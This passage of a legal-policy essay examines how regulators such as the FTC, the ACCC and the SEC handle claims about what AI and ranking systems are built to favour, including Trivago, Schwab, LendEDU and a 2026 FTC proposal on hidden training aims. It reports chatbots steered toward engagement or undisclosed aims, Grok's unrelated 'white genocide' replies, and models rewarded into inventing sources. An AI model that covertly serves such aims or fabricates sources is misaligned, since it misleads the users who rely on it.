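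The definition doesn't specify what data a test must use, but other parts of the order largely do. Workado's evidence must be sufficient to show that the particular claim is true, so a test on research abstracts can't support a claim about marketing copy. The company must also keep records of why its test data are "sufficient and appropriate given the expected use cases" and of how it prevented overlap between training and test data, since a model can score well on examples it has memorized. By analogy, a developer that says its chatbot puts users first would need to test it on conversations like the ones its users have, including some in which a worse answer would earn the developer more money.

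The standards are those of the relevant profession. NIST's tests make them fairly definite for facial recognition. They are much less definite for claims about what a chatbot favours, and the last Pfizer factor presents the same difficulty. A developer might object that it cannot comply if experts accept no method for proving its claim. The FTC would probably answer that the developer should make a narrower claim.

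The two orders also differ in the evidence they allow. Workado may rely on "other evidence" besides tests and studies, at least where experts in its field would not require scientific evidence. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp., Decision and Order* (2024) allows only "competent and reliable testing" for claims about accuracy or bias. Under Workado's wording, a developer might be able to support a claim about its training objective with its training code and logs, whereas under IntelliVision's it would have to test the finished system. Workado's wording is better suited to claims about what the developer rewarded, and IntelliVision's to claims about how the system behaves.

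Workado must have evidence for a claim when it first makes the claim and each time it repeats it. The evidence must also be adequate in "timeliness", which should stop Workado from relying on tests of a model it has since replaced. Both orders also require the company to keep any evidence that "contradicts, qualifies, or otherwise calls into question" its advertising claims, so it can't lawfully delete unfavorable evaluations and keep only the favorable ones.

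Workado's order covers how well its products detect AI content, and IntelliVision's covers accuracy, bias and resistance to spoofing (fooling the software with a photo or video). Neither specifically covers claims about training. IntelliVision could apparently advertise "trained on five million faces" without breaching its order, unless buyers took the number as a claim about accuracy, as many probably would. A false number would still violate Section 5, but the FTC would have to bring a new case. An order covering optimization claims would need to name the training objective and the measures the company uses to choose between versions.

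### Robot lawyers, weapons scanners and hospital notes

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and it may no longer claim without evidence that the service performs like a real lawyer. To support the slogan, the company would have needed to give the software and human lawyers the same legal problems and have qualified people judge the results.

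Evolv Technologies sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools and advertised that they detected weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. The FTC's November 2024 complaint cited failures including a seven-inch knife that the scanners missed and a student later used in a stabbing, and false alarms over ordinary school items. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let certain schools cancel their contracts. A more sensitive scanner catches more knives but also stops more laptops, so a seller who claims to detect weapons and ignore harmless items needs to measure both error rates at the same setting.

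State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer protection laws. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often its summaries contained serious fabrications) of less than 1 per 100,000. Texas alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. If it advertises such a figure, it must now disclose what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate it.

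Some arithmetic shows how demanding Pieces' claim was. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding no severe error in $n$ randomly chosen summaries would be

$$(1 - 0.00001)^n,$$

which falls below 5% only when $n$ reaches about 300,000. A company would therefore have to check roughly 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors before it could make the claim with 95% confidence. If it used another AI model to do the checking, it would need evidence that the checker notices severe errors.

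"AI-powered" is a much vaguer claim. The NAD, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, has reviewed its use for a baby monitor. A manufacturer can substantiate the literal claim by showing that the monitor runs a trained model. But if parents take "AI-powered" to mean that the monitor understands what a baby needs, the manufacturer needs tests with babies, because a description of the software wouldn't support that claim.

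### When the advertised product did not exist

Some recent cases involve little dispute about evidence, because the FTC alleged that the product was not what the seller described. Cox Media Group (CMG) sold small businesses a marketing service called "Active Listening". CMG claimed that AI detected relevant conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers, so that a business could advertise to people who had just been talking about its product. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation, Complaint* (2026), the service used no voice data, and CMG was reselling data brokers' email lists at a significant markup. The FTC also alleged that only a fraction of the people on the lists lived near the businesses that bought them.

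CMG agreed to pay $880,000, and two smaller firms that had worked with it paid $25,000 each. The FTC added that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting people's conversations without adequate consent would also have broken the law. The orders became final in August 2026 and last 20 years. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) says they impose a duty to substantiate claims, but the prohibition it reports is on misrepresentation. CMG has to keep whatever it relied on for a claim, which is weaker than Workado's duty to have competent evidence before making one.

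The Growth Cave and Air AI cases are even further from optimization claims, because the main promise in both was money. Growth Cave, which settled with the FTC in January 2026, sold business opportunities by promising high earnings and AI software that would do much of the work. The FTC alleged that both promises were false. The FTC sued Air AI in federal court in Arizona in August 2025, alleging that the company misrepresented how well its services performed, how much buyers would earn and whether they could get refunds. In March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with an $18 million judgment. CFO Dive reported that the judgment is largely suspended because the defendants can't pay it. They will pay $50,000 and may no longer sell business opportunities.

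### What the FTC can make a company do

The FTC's order against Workado imposes no fine. The company has to email its subscribers about the settlement, preserve its evidence and file compliance reports for several years. If it breaks the order, each violation can cost up to $53,088. The FTC usually can't impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive claim unless the seller has broken a specific rule or ignored a formal notice that the conduct was unlawful.

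Getting refunds for buyers is also difficult. The FTC used to seek them in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which authorizes injunctions, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) does not allow courts to order repayment. The main remaining route is Section 19 of the Act, which allows refunds when a company has broken certain FTC rules. The FTC could use Section 19 against Air AI because it had charged the company under rules on telemarketing and business opportunities, but no such rule covers what a developer says about its training.

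To obtain refunds without a rule violation, the FTC has to win a final order in its own administrative process and then persuade a federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that sincerely believed its model was optimized for users, but had never checked, might well avoid paying refunds, even though the substantiation rule does not excuse sincere belief.

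The first step of that route has also become less secure. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out an FTC order against Intuit over its advertising of "free" TurboTax software. According to Kelley Drye's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FTC's Cease-and-Desist Order Against Intuit* (2026), the court reasoned that deceptive advertising claims derive from the common law of fraud, so a federal court must decide them, not the agency. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) discussed what the ruling means for the agency's ability to obtain money. The ruling binds only courts in that circuit, and it doesn't obviously affect orders that a company has consented to.

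Most of the AI orders are consent orders, so they are weak evidence of what a court would uphold, though they are good evidence of what the FTC asks for. Workado and IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC needed only "reason to believe" that the companies had broken the law to issue its complaints, and no judge decided whether it was right. The complaint against Workado alleges that the 98% claim was "false or misleading, or was not substantiated", so the settlement doesn't establish which theory would have succeeded. A developer accused of making an unsupported optimization claim could contest almost everything, including whether the words state a fact.

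### Why the FTC set aside the Rytr order

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant whose features included drafting customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that some subscribers had used it to produce hundreds or thousands of reviews, and Rytr accepted an order banning the company from offering the feature. The FTC cancelled that order on December 22, 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the agency's first action under the AI Action Plan, in which the White House told it to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

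The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025) gives the legal reasoning. The original complaint had accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive, a theory that Ferguson, dissenting in 2024, argued would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers. The commissioners found that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote any deceptive marketing, that Rytr knew its customers were using the reviews unlawfully, or that anyone published the reviews. They also found that the tool was not inherently deceptive, since a customer could use it to draft an honest review. The complaint had also called the feature unfair, but the commissioners found that it had not adequately alleged that the feature was likely to cause substantial injury.

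This objection to the Rytr case is sound, but it has little bearing on substantiation because the FTC had not accused Rytr of making an unsupported claim about its own product. In the order, the agency promised to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI" and cited DoNotPay as an example. Its record fits that promise. Commissioners approved the final IntelliVision order 5-0 in the last days of the Biden administration and the final Workado order 3-0 under Ferguson's chairmanship.

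The promise refers to capabilities, though, rather than to what a system is tuned to favour. The Rytr order also suggests that the agency would now look for a deceptive statement, buyers it was likely to mislead, and a remedy that doesn't ban a useful feature. A case about an express optimization claim could meet all three conditions, since the usual remedy would be to require the developer to stop making the claim or get evidence for it.

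## Cases about what an algorithm was built to favour

Regulators have also brought cases about what a company set up its system to favour. These are closer to disputes over optimization claims than cases about accuracy figures are. The most thorough was in Australia, where expert witnesses analysed a hotel website's ranking formula.

### Trivago's "best price"

Trivago runs a website that compares hotel prices from online booking sites. In television advertisements, it told Australians that the site made it easy to "find the ideal hotel for the best price", and in some it added that the site showed all the prices for "the exact same room". For each hotel in a search, the website displayed one offer in large green type, with white space around it and a button to click. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued in 2018, alleging that the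 advertisements promised the cheapest rate and that the layout presented the green offer as the cheapest or as better than the others in some other way.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), Justice Moshinsky agreed on both points. Trivago had admitted the first, which covered the period to April 2018, but contested the second. The judge found that claim in the colour, size and position of the offer, although it didn't appear in words anywhere.

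A full bench of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Trivago's appeal. The judges reasoned that people who use search engines know that no human picks the results, and expect an automatic ranking "likely to be optimal for the searcher". If a court took the same view of a chatbot that recommends a hotel, its developer could have made an implied optimization claim without publishing anything about optimization.

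Booking sites paid Trivago a fee each time someone clicked on one of their offers, whether or not that person went on to book. They set the fee by bidding. If a bid fell below Trivago's minimum, the offer did not appear at all, so visitors sometimes never saw the cheapest room. A formula gave each offer a composite score, and the offer with the highest score took the green position. The inputs included the price, the bid, a "priority modifier" that adjusted the bid, and several figures about the hotel and the competing offers. Another input, called the gain, reflected what Trivago could expect to earn from showing an offer:

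$$\text{gain} = \text{predicted click rate} \times \text{bid} \times \text{priority modifier}.$$

The formula took no account of free breakfast, cancellation terms or anything else about the room apart from its price.

### What the experts did with the formula

The ACCC's expert on the algorithm was Victor Bajanov, an executive at the Australian data firm Quantium, and Trivago's was David Parkes, a Harvard professor. The experts had the source code, written descriptions of the formula, and data on offers in four capital cities on three dates in 2017 and 2018. They gave evidence in closed court to protect Trivago's trade secrets.

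They disagreed about how much the payments mattered. Bajanov didn't have all of the formula's weights at first, so he reverse engineered it and found that price affected an offer's score more than the bid did. But he thought the better question was what decided which offer won, so he trained a separate machine-learning model to predict the winning offer from the inputs and measured how much each input contributed to the predictions. By this measure, the bid accounted for 53% to 59% of the result, depending on the date, and price for no more than 1%.

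Parkes called this use of the method "critically flawed". He had Trivago's actual weights, so he varied the inputs and reran the formula to see which offer would win. By this measure, price accounted for 45.5% to 60%, and the bid for 33.8% to 44.8%. He attributed Bajanov's result to serious contenders having already converged on similar prices, which left the bid to decide between them. He compared this to apartments in his neighbourhood, which all rent for about the same amount. A model trained on them would give natural light more weight than rent, even though the rents are similar because tenants care about them.

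An invented formula shows how both could be right:

$$\text{score} = -\text{price} + 5 \times \text{bid}.$$

Suppose one site offers a room at \$200 and bids \$1, and another offers it at \$202 and bids \$2. The offers score −195 and −192, so the more expensive one wins, and only its higher bid explains why. But the second site would lose if it raised its price by \$4, so price matters a great deal too. Bajanov's second method explains the results that occurred, and Parkes's method predicts what would happen if the inputs changed.

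The experts eventually agreed that each method was valid for the question it addressed, and Moshinsky declined to choose between them. He noted that even on Trivago's own expert evidence, the bid was "a very significant factor".

The results were not in dispute. In 66.8% of listings, Trivago had given the green position to an offer when a cheaper one existed, counting cheaper offers that the website had hidden because of low bids. In those cases, a difference in bids explained the choice better than anything else, and 95.9% of the green offers had a higher bid than the cheapest offer. The price gap was usually small, though. The green offer was within 1% of the lowest price in 63.1% of listings, and more than 10% above it in only about one in nine.

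### The defence that payment signals quality

Trivago argued that a high bid could be a sign of a better offer. A booking site will pay more for a click if it expects the visitor to book, and visitors are more likely to book a room with free cancellation or breakfast. Parkes tested this on 85 listings from three days in 2019 in which the green offer was not the cheapest. He found that the two offers usually differed in ways other than price, and that where the differences were statistically significant they favoured the green offer.

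Moshinsky wasn't persuaded, because neither expert could see how booking sites decided what to bid. Parkes had also put no value on the extra features, so nobody could say whether a feature such as breakfast was worth the higher price. An economist who made a similar argument for Trivago had not checked it against any data. The judge was right to want evidence as well as a plausible argument, and OpenAI would need similar evidence for its argument that return visits show ChatGPT is useful.

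Trivago also pointed to its disclosures. From October 2017, visitors who hovered over an information button could read that the ranking took account of "the level of compensation provided by the booking sites", and from April 2019 the page included the words "How payments to us affect ranking". The trial judge called the early explanations opaque, and the appeal judges agreed that text visible only by hovering could not undo the impression the page created. By January 2018, visitors had clicked a green offer in about 20 million sessions and had seen the full list of deals in fewer than 5 million.

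The legal standard was whether the conduct was misleading or likely to mislead an ordinary or reasonable consumer, and the ACCC carried the burden of proof. This made it a case about falsity rather than the lack of a reasonable basis. The judge didn't need to decide whether Trivago chose the green offer "primarily" by payment, as the ACCC had alleged, because it was enough that in many cases the offer was neither the cheapest nor better in some other way. The ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers* uses the more careful phrase "significant weight".

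The Federal Court of Australia set the penalty in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022). Trivago had proposed at most A\$15 million and the ACCC at least A\$90 million, and Moshinsky ordered A\$44.7 million. People had clicked about 57 million times on green offers that weren't the cheapest, and he put their loss at around A\$30 million. He found that Trivago had designed the formula and the website intentionally, in the sense that neither was an accident. But he doubted that the evidence was enough to establish the ACCC's allegations about the company's state of mind, and he reached no conclusion about its senior managers. A regulator can therefore win a case like this without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

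### Schwab's cash allocation

In June 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against three Charles Schwab subsidiaries over a robo-adviser, a service that automatically chooses and manages a client's investments. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's disclosures said that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much of each portfolio to hold in cash, and that the service would seek "optimal" returns. Schwab also advertised that it charged no advisory or hidden fees.

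Schwab earned money from the cash. It moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it received and the interest it paid to clients. Suppose a client has \$50,000 with Schwab, a tenth of it in cash. If the cash earns 1% while the other investments earn 6%, the client gives up \$250 a year. If the bank lends the money at 3%, Schwab makes \$100. (These figures are invented.)

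The SEC found that, according to Schwab's own data, the cash would leave clients earning less under most market conditions while taking the same amount of risk. This undercuts the defence that cash makes a portfolio safer. Gurbir Grewal, the agency's enforcement director, said the amount of cash was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

The decisive evidence was Schwab's own analysis of how its allocation would affect clients. The SEC therefore didn't need to infer Schwab's aims from the portfolios themselves, which would have been difficult because an honest adviser might also hold a lot of cash. The SEC also had unusually good access because its staff routinely examine investment advisers, and examinations of Schwab contributed to the investigation. The FTC has no comparable program for inspecting AI developers.

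"Optimal" is as vague as "optimized", and a seller might call either word puffery. The SEC treated Schwab's language as misleading because the company held figures that contradicted it. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to hold developers to their optimization claims, but it is not a precedent for the FTC. Schwab made the statements in legally required disclosures, and the SEC relied on the antifraud provisions of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Advisers also have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests first, which chatbot developers generally do not owe their users.

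Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings. It agreed to pay about \$52 million in profits and interest and a \$135 million penalty, and to hire an independent consultant to review its policies on disclosures, advertising and marketing. The review did not cover the portfolio method itself. In the disclosures attached to its press release, Schwab told prospective clients to understand "the role of cash and the way Schwab earns income" from it before enrolling.

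### LendEDU's paid rankings

The closest the FTC has come to a case about an optimization claim may be its 2020 settlement with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. According to the Federal Register's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), the company described its rate tables, star ratings and rankings as "objective", "honest", "accurate" and "unbiased". The FTC alleged that LendEDU also claimed advertisers' payments did not affect the information on its website, but gave higher rankings and ratings to companies that paid.

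The best evidence was a set of emails the FTC found between LendEDU's employees and advertisers. According to the legal website Mondaq, they showed that an advertiser's rank depended on how much it paid LendEDU per click. Nobody needed to argue about how much of the ranking the payments explained, because a claim that payments have no effect is false if they have any effect. That makes it easier to disprove than a claim that payments are a minor factor.

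LendEDU's alleged denial resembles OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI has also used the word "unbiased". The resemblance is only in the wording. Nobody has produced emails in which OpenAI sells a place in an answer. But the case establishes that the FTC is willing to treat this kind of statement as a factual claim. All five commissioners voted for the complaint.

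The FTC charged LendEDU with deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act, alleging that its claims were false. It also accused the company of posting fake reviews of itself. LendEDU agreed to pay \$350,000 without admitting or denying the allegations (Garrett, 2020, *Lender Ranking Website Accused By FTC Of Misleading Rankings*). No court tested the emails or heard the company's explanation for them.

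### Meta and time spent

Meta has faced a much larger set of suits from the states. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a House committee in March 2021 that he did not give the Facebook and Instagram feed teams goals for increasing the time people spend. This is an optimization claim, like OpenAI's denial that it optimizes for time spent, and targets or performance reviews from the period could show whether it was true.

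In 2023, 29 states jointly sued Meta in federal court in California, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding this from the public. They also accused it of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, a claim unrelated to what the feeds favour. Nine other attorneys general sued in their own states.

The federal trial began in Oakland in August 2026 and lasted about a week. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had started to testify, and Zuckerberg was due to follow. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta then agreed to pay \$17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. Virginia's attorney general said afterwards that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public". That remains an allegation, because the jury never reached a verdict.

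The sum is about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue and far larger than anything the FTC has obtained over a claim about an AI product. But it is poor evidence that Meta lied about time spent. A company might pay to avoid many risks at a trial like this one, and we can't tell from the amount which of the states' claims worried Meta most.

The terms Ortutay reported would mostly change the product. Meta agreed to cap children's daily time on the apps, build in pauses, stop push notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts. These measures could reduce the time children spend on the apps, whatever the feeds favour. Parents would not learn from them what the feeds favour, and a duty to substantiate claims about the feeds would have been a useful addition.

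A verdict on time spent would also have required deciding what the claim means. Feeds typically rank posts by predicting what a user will do, such as comment or watch to the end, and adding up the predictions with different weights. An engineer could leave time out of the sum and still produce a feed that keeps people scrolling, because people who comment and watch also stay longer. "We don't set goals for time spent" could therefore be true of a feed even if it was built to keep people there.

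### How far the comparison carries to language models

In the Trivago case, the experts had a short list of named inputs and a formula that combined them. They could raise one site's bid, keep everything else the same and see whether its offer won. A language model has no input called "payment to the developer". Its data, rewards and learned habits all end up in unlabelled parameters, and even an expert with all of them couldn't look up how much weight the model gives to the user's interests.

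The closest equivalent to Trivago's formula is the developer's training code. An expert with access to it could check which rewards the developer used, whether return visits were among them, and how the developer combined them. That would provide much of the evidence needed to test a claim about the training objective.

Even the Trivago formula was partly opaque, because its priority modifier depended heavily on a "landing page score" whose calculation neither expert could analyse. Trivago had described the score as a measure of how good a booking site's page was for users, but it called no employee to explain the calculation. Moshinsky therefore refused to accept that the score measured quality. Developers should expect the same response if they present a reward model's output as a "helpfulness score" without evidence that it tracks what helps users.

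Reading the weights can also give the wrong impression, as the dispute between Bajanov and Parkes suggests. Imagine a developer that scores answers during training by

$$R = 0.9H + 0.1E,$$

where $H$ is a helpfulness score and $E$ predicts whether the user will return. The developer could truthfully say that helpfulness has 90% of the weight. But suppose the candidate answers to a typical question are almost equally helpful, so that $H$ has a standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies) of 0.1, while $E$ has one of 2. If the two vary independently, the share of the variation in $R$ that comes from $E$ is

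$$\frac{(0.1 \times 2)^2}{(0.9 \times 0.1)^2 + (0.1 \times 2)^2} \approx 83\%.$$

In that case, the prediction of return visits would usually determine which answers training reinforced. Disclosing only the weight given to each score would mislead buyers, so the developer would also need to report how much each score varies among the answers being compared.

The court could also check Trivago's claim against an obvious benchmark, the lowest price. Every listing included that price, so the experts only had to count how often the green offer was not the cheapest. The data contain no such benchmark for "most helpful". A narrower claim can be easier to check. If a developer says that a sponsor's payments don't change its chatbot's product recommendations, a tester could compare the recommendations with and without the sponsorship.

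The experts examined data from three days, and the court used their results to judge conduct that lasted almost three years. That was reasonable for one pricing formula but would be risky for a chatbot whose model keeps changing. By the time of the penalty hearing, Trivago was holding monthly meetings where its lawyers and team leaders discussed planned changes to the algorithm and proposed A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. AI developers could do the same.

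The kind of evidence used against Schwab and LendEDU is easier to apply to AI developers, because it consisted of what people inside the companies had calculated or written. Developers keep similar records of why they chose a reward or released one version over another. An email showing that a developer rewarded answers for keeping users online would refute its claim that it didn't. Proving an optimization claim from such records is harder, because a developer sets a reward and then has to find out what the model learned from it, whereas Schwab could simply set the share of cash it wanted.

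The burden of proof would therefore matter more for a language model than it did for Trivago. The gap in the evidence about the landing page score hurt Trivago because Trivago was relying on the score. If the ACCC had needed to know how the score worked to prove its case, the same gap would have helped the company. A regulator trying to prove that a claim about a chatbot is false would constantly run into gaps like this. Under a substantiation rule, the developer would have to fill them before making the claim.

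## Whether the rule reaches undisclosed training aims

Regulators acted against Workado, Trivago and LendEDU over something each company had told or shown its customers. A developer might try to avoid similar action by never saying what it trains its system to favour. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would make silence riskier. The agency argued that a company can deceive users by steering an AI system towards an aim they don't know about, because its marketing has already implied something else.

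### What the FTC proposed

The idea came from the White House. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, telling the FTC to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". He tried in an earlier order on "woke AI", Executive Order 14319, to keep ideas such as "critical race theory" and "unconscious bias" out of the models the federal government buys. The FTC (2026) announced its proposal after a 2-0 vote, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, invited comments on "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

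The FTC concluded from the marketing slogans of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that AI companies have told buyers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give the "best output possible" within the limits of technology and resources. It also said people have learned to trust chatbots with their schoolwork, health, money and relationships. It therefore thinks users reasonably expect a system to pursue the objective they give it. The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, says the FTC treats accuracy as what users expect unless a company tells them otherwise. The agency conceded that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that this "will often be consistent with consumers' reasonable expectations".

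On this account, a company probably deceives users if it deliberately steers outputs away from what they asked for or would expect and doesn't tell them. The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices". The company's motive makes no difference, whether it steers outputs to comply with a state law, calm public pressure over political topics or promote its own policy views.

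The FTC excluded hallucinations that result from the limits of the technology. This exclusion is sensible, but its boundary is unclear. If a developer rewards confident answers because raters like them, and the model learns to invent sources, the invented sources are partly a technical failure and partly a result of what the developer chose to reward. In a footnote, the agency also exempted refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect, and limits a company imposes for cybersecurity.

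A company can avoid deceiving anyone by making "truthful, non-misleading representations about the aims of its model", according to an extract in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). These representations must be clear and conspicuous, and more prominent the further they depart from what users would assume. A general disclaimer probably won't be enough, and Steptoe noted that the FTC gave little guidance about what would be.

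Comments closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final policy statement as of December 2026. A final statement would not create new legal duties. Policy statements are normally the least binding form of guidance an agency issues, as the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner noted in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

### Hiding an aim and lacking evidence for a stated one

The proposal mixes two theories. Under the first, concealment, a developer deceives users by hiding an aim they wouldn't expect. Under the second, substantiation, a developer that states an aim must have evidence for the statement. The FTC restated the substantiation rule early in the document, but most of its argument is about concealment.

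If a company sells subscriptions to a chatbot, the theories give different results depending on what the company rewards in training, what it advertises and what it has checked.

| What the company does | Concealment theory | Substantiation theory |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards longer conversations in training and says nothing about its aims | Deceptive if users reasonably expect otherwise | No violation unless its marketing implies a different aim |
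| Rewards longer conversations and advertises "We do not optimize for time spent" | Deceptive | Violation |
| Doesn't optimize for time spent and advertises the same line, but has never checked | Nothing hidden | Violation, although the claim is true |
| Advertises the same line truthfully and holds adequate evidence | Nothing hidden | No violation |

The concealment theory has good support when a company has said something that its hidden aim contradicts. LendEDU, for example, allegedly denied that payments affected its rankings while selling places in them. The theory is much harder to support when the company has said nothing. In a 1984 case about International Harvester tractors, which could spray hot fuel when a driver loosened the cap, the FTC decided that the company's failure to warn farmers was unfair but not deceptive. Buyers may have wrong ideas about countless things that sellers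 don't mention, and the commissioners didn't want to treat every such silence as deception.

The FTC's argument therefore depends mostly on the implied promise of the "best output possible." If AI companies have made that promise, hiding a contrary aim makes it a half-truth. If they haven't, their silence looks more like International Harvester's, and the FTC would need an unfairness theory, on which the proposal took no position. It would have to prove a substantial injury that users couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere didn't outweigh. Sayyed argued that getting a politically disagreeable answer is not that sort of injury. He is probably right, but a chatbot that steered people to more expensive hotels would cost them money, and the Trivago court estimated a loss of that kind.

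The substantiation theory needs less new law. An express factual claim already needs a reasonable basis, and in IntelliVision the FTC treated a statement about training as a factual claim. The new step is to treat an aim as something a company can prove. IntelliVision only had to count the people in its training data, but experts have no agreed way to show what a model has learned to favour.

The substantiation theory applies to an undisclosed training aim only if the developer has made an express or implied claim that the aim would contradict. A developer that makes no such claim doesn't need evidence about its aims.

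Combining the theories could create a very large obligation. If every AI company implicitly promises the best possible output, each one needs evidence for that promise before it sells anything. It is hard to see what evidence would be enough, and the obligation would be based on slogans.

A developer that follows the FTC's advice and discloses its model's aims makes an express claim about them, so it needs evidence that the claim is accurate. If it writes "we balance helpfulness against return visits", it should know how much each influenced training. Without this evidence, it could disclose a previously hidden aim but describe it inaccurately.

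### One promise for a whole industry

Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, objected to how the agency found the implied claim. He wanted copy tests for each company, and he argued that the FTC had weakened its own inference. Once it accepted that users expect a system to pursue several objectives, it had to explain which undisclosed ones would surprise them. It didn't, and it admitted in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

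An unclear boundary is not necessarily unworkable, because the FTC brings deception cases one at a time and courts are used to deciding borderline cases. It is a bigger problem in a document meant to tell companies in advance what they may do.

Sayyed also thought the FTC had assumed too quickly that its implied claim was material. In its 1983 letter on deception, the agency promised "special caution" about the materiality of some implied claims, though it presumes materiality for claims about central characteristics such as performance or safety. Sayyed accepted that users may well care whether a chatbot has a hidden agenda, but he wanted the FTC to prove this in litigated cases, particularly where the alleged distortion affects only some answers on contested topics. This seems right, because a hidden aim that affects every product recommendation is much more likely to count as a central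 characteristic than one that affects a few answers about history.

His argument from market pressure is less convincing. The FTC said in the same letter that it would look closely before bringing a case about a product that is inexpensive, often bought and easy to evaluate, because sellers of such products have to satisfy their customers. Sayyed thought many chatbots fit this description, since people use them constantly and compare them side by side. Users can learn from a comparison which chatbot writes better code, but not which one a company has tuned to keep them coming back, just as Pantron's satisfied customers could not tell from using its shampoo whether it worked.

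Sayyed then applied the substantiation rule to the FTC itself. He wrote that the agency's evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts was a single news account of one employee's remarks. He suggested that it gather better evidence under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to order companies to file reports about their business. These reports could cover what companies claim, what their customers expect and whether companies actually steer their models this way. This is worth doing whether or not the proposal is adopted, because nobody outside the companies has a good idea of how often they train for aims they don't mention.

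### Whose aims count as hidden

The FTC's examples of steering all involve ideas associated with the political left: "equity", "historical injustices", disparate impact (unequal results for different groups, whether or not anyone intended them) and "left-wing ideology". Sayyed compared these examples with the exemptions. An undisclosed safety refusal also steers a user away from her objective, yet the FTC exempted some refusals without explaining why they don't deceive her.

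The exemptions may be defensible, because most people probably expect a chatbot to refuse to write malware, and a refusal they expect doesn't mislead them. But the FTC would need evidence of that expectation, just as it would need evidence that users don't expect "equity". Sayyed proposed a neutral rule, under which an undisclosed aim is actionable only if the evidence shows that users had a specific contrary expectation and that the difference was material.

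A neutral rule would also cover commercial aims. None of the motives for steering in Steptoe's account is commercial, an odd omission for a consumer protection agency. Time spent, return visits and advertising revenue are at least as likely as ideology to pull a chatbot away from what its users want, as they have with search engines and social media for years.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation offered real incidents that the FTC might have used. In May 2025, xAI's Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and that November it told users that Elon Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. The groups wrote that the FTC had never investigated xAI over such episodes, and they expected the agency to enforce the proposal unequally, against Anthropic in particular.

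Either incident would be a better test of the concealment theory than a hypothetical about historical injustices. Still, the answers alone don't show that the company intended them. xAI blamed the South Africa episode on an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, and the FTC would need the company's records to check that explanation.

### No unaltered model to compare with

The three groups also objected on technical grounds that the FTC wrote about steering as though a model had an accurate natural state that a developer could push it away from. In the strictest technical sense, they wrote, a pretrained model is "accurate" when its probabilities match those of its training text, whether or not that text is true. Every later stage of training depends on the developer's judgement about which answers are better. No stage is purely factual, so the FTC can't tell a developer to go back to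 one. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's commentary, likewise traced the proposal to a misunderstanding of how companies build AI systems and of what "accurate" means.

A model as a whole has no neutral baseline, which seriously weakens any general duty not to "suppress accuracy". This is much less of a problem for narrower claims, which often supply their own baseline. If a developer says sponsors don't affect its recommendations, the baseline is what the model would recommend if nobody had paid, whether or not that recommendation is neutral in some deeper sense.

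Sayyed's proposed revision would similarly limit the FTC to objectively verifiable matters, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources the company named or avoided data it had promised not to use. It would exclude the quality or viewpoint of advice and creative writing. The claim "optimized for what is most helpful to you" fits neither category neatly. The FTC can't measure helpfulness itself, but it could check whether the developer used any measure of it and what else the developer rewarded.

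### The First Amendment

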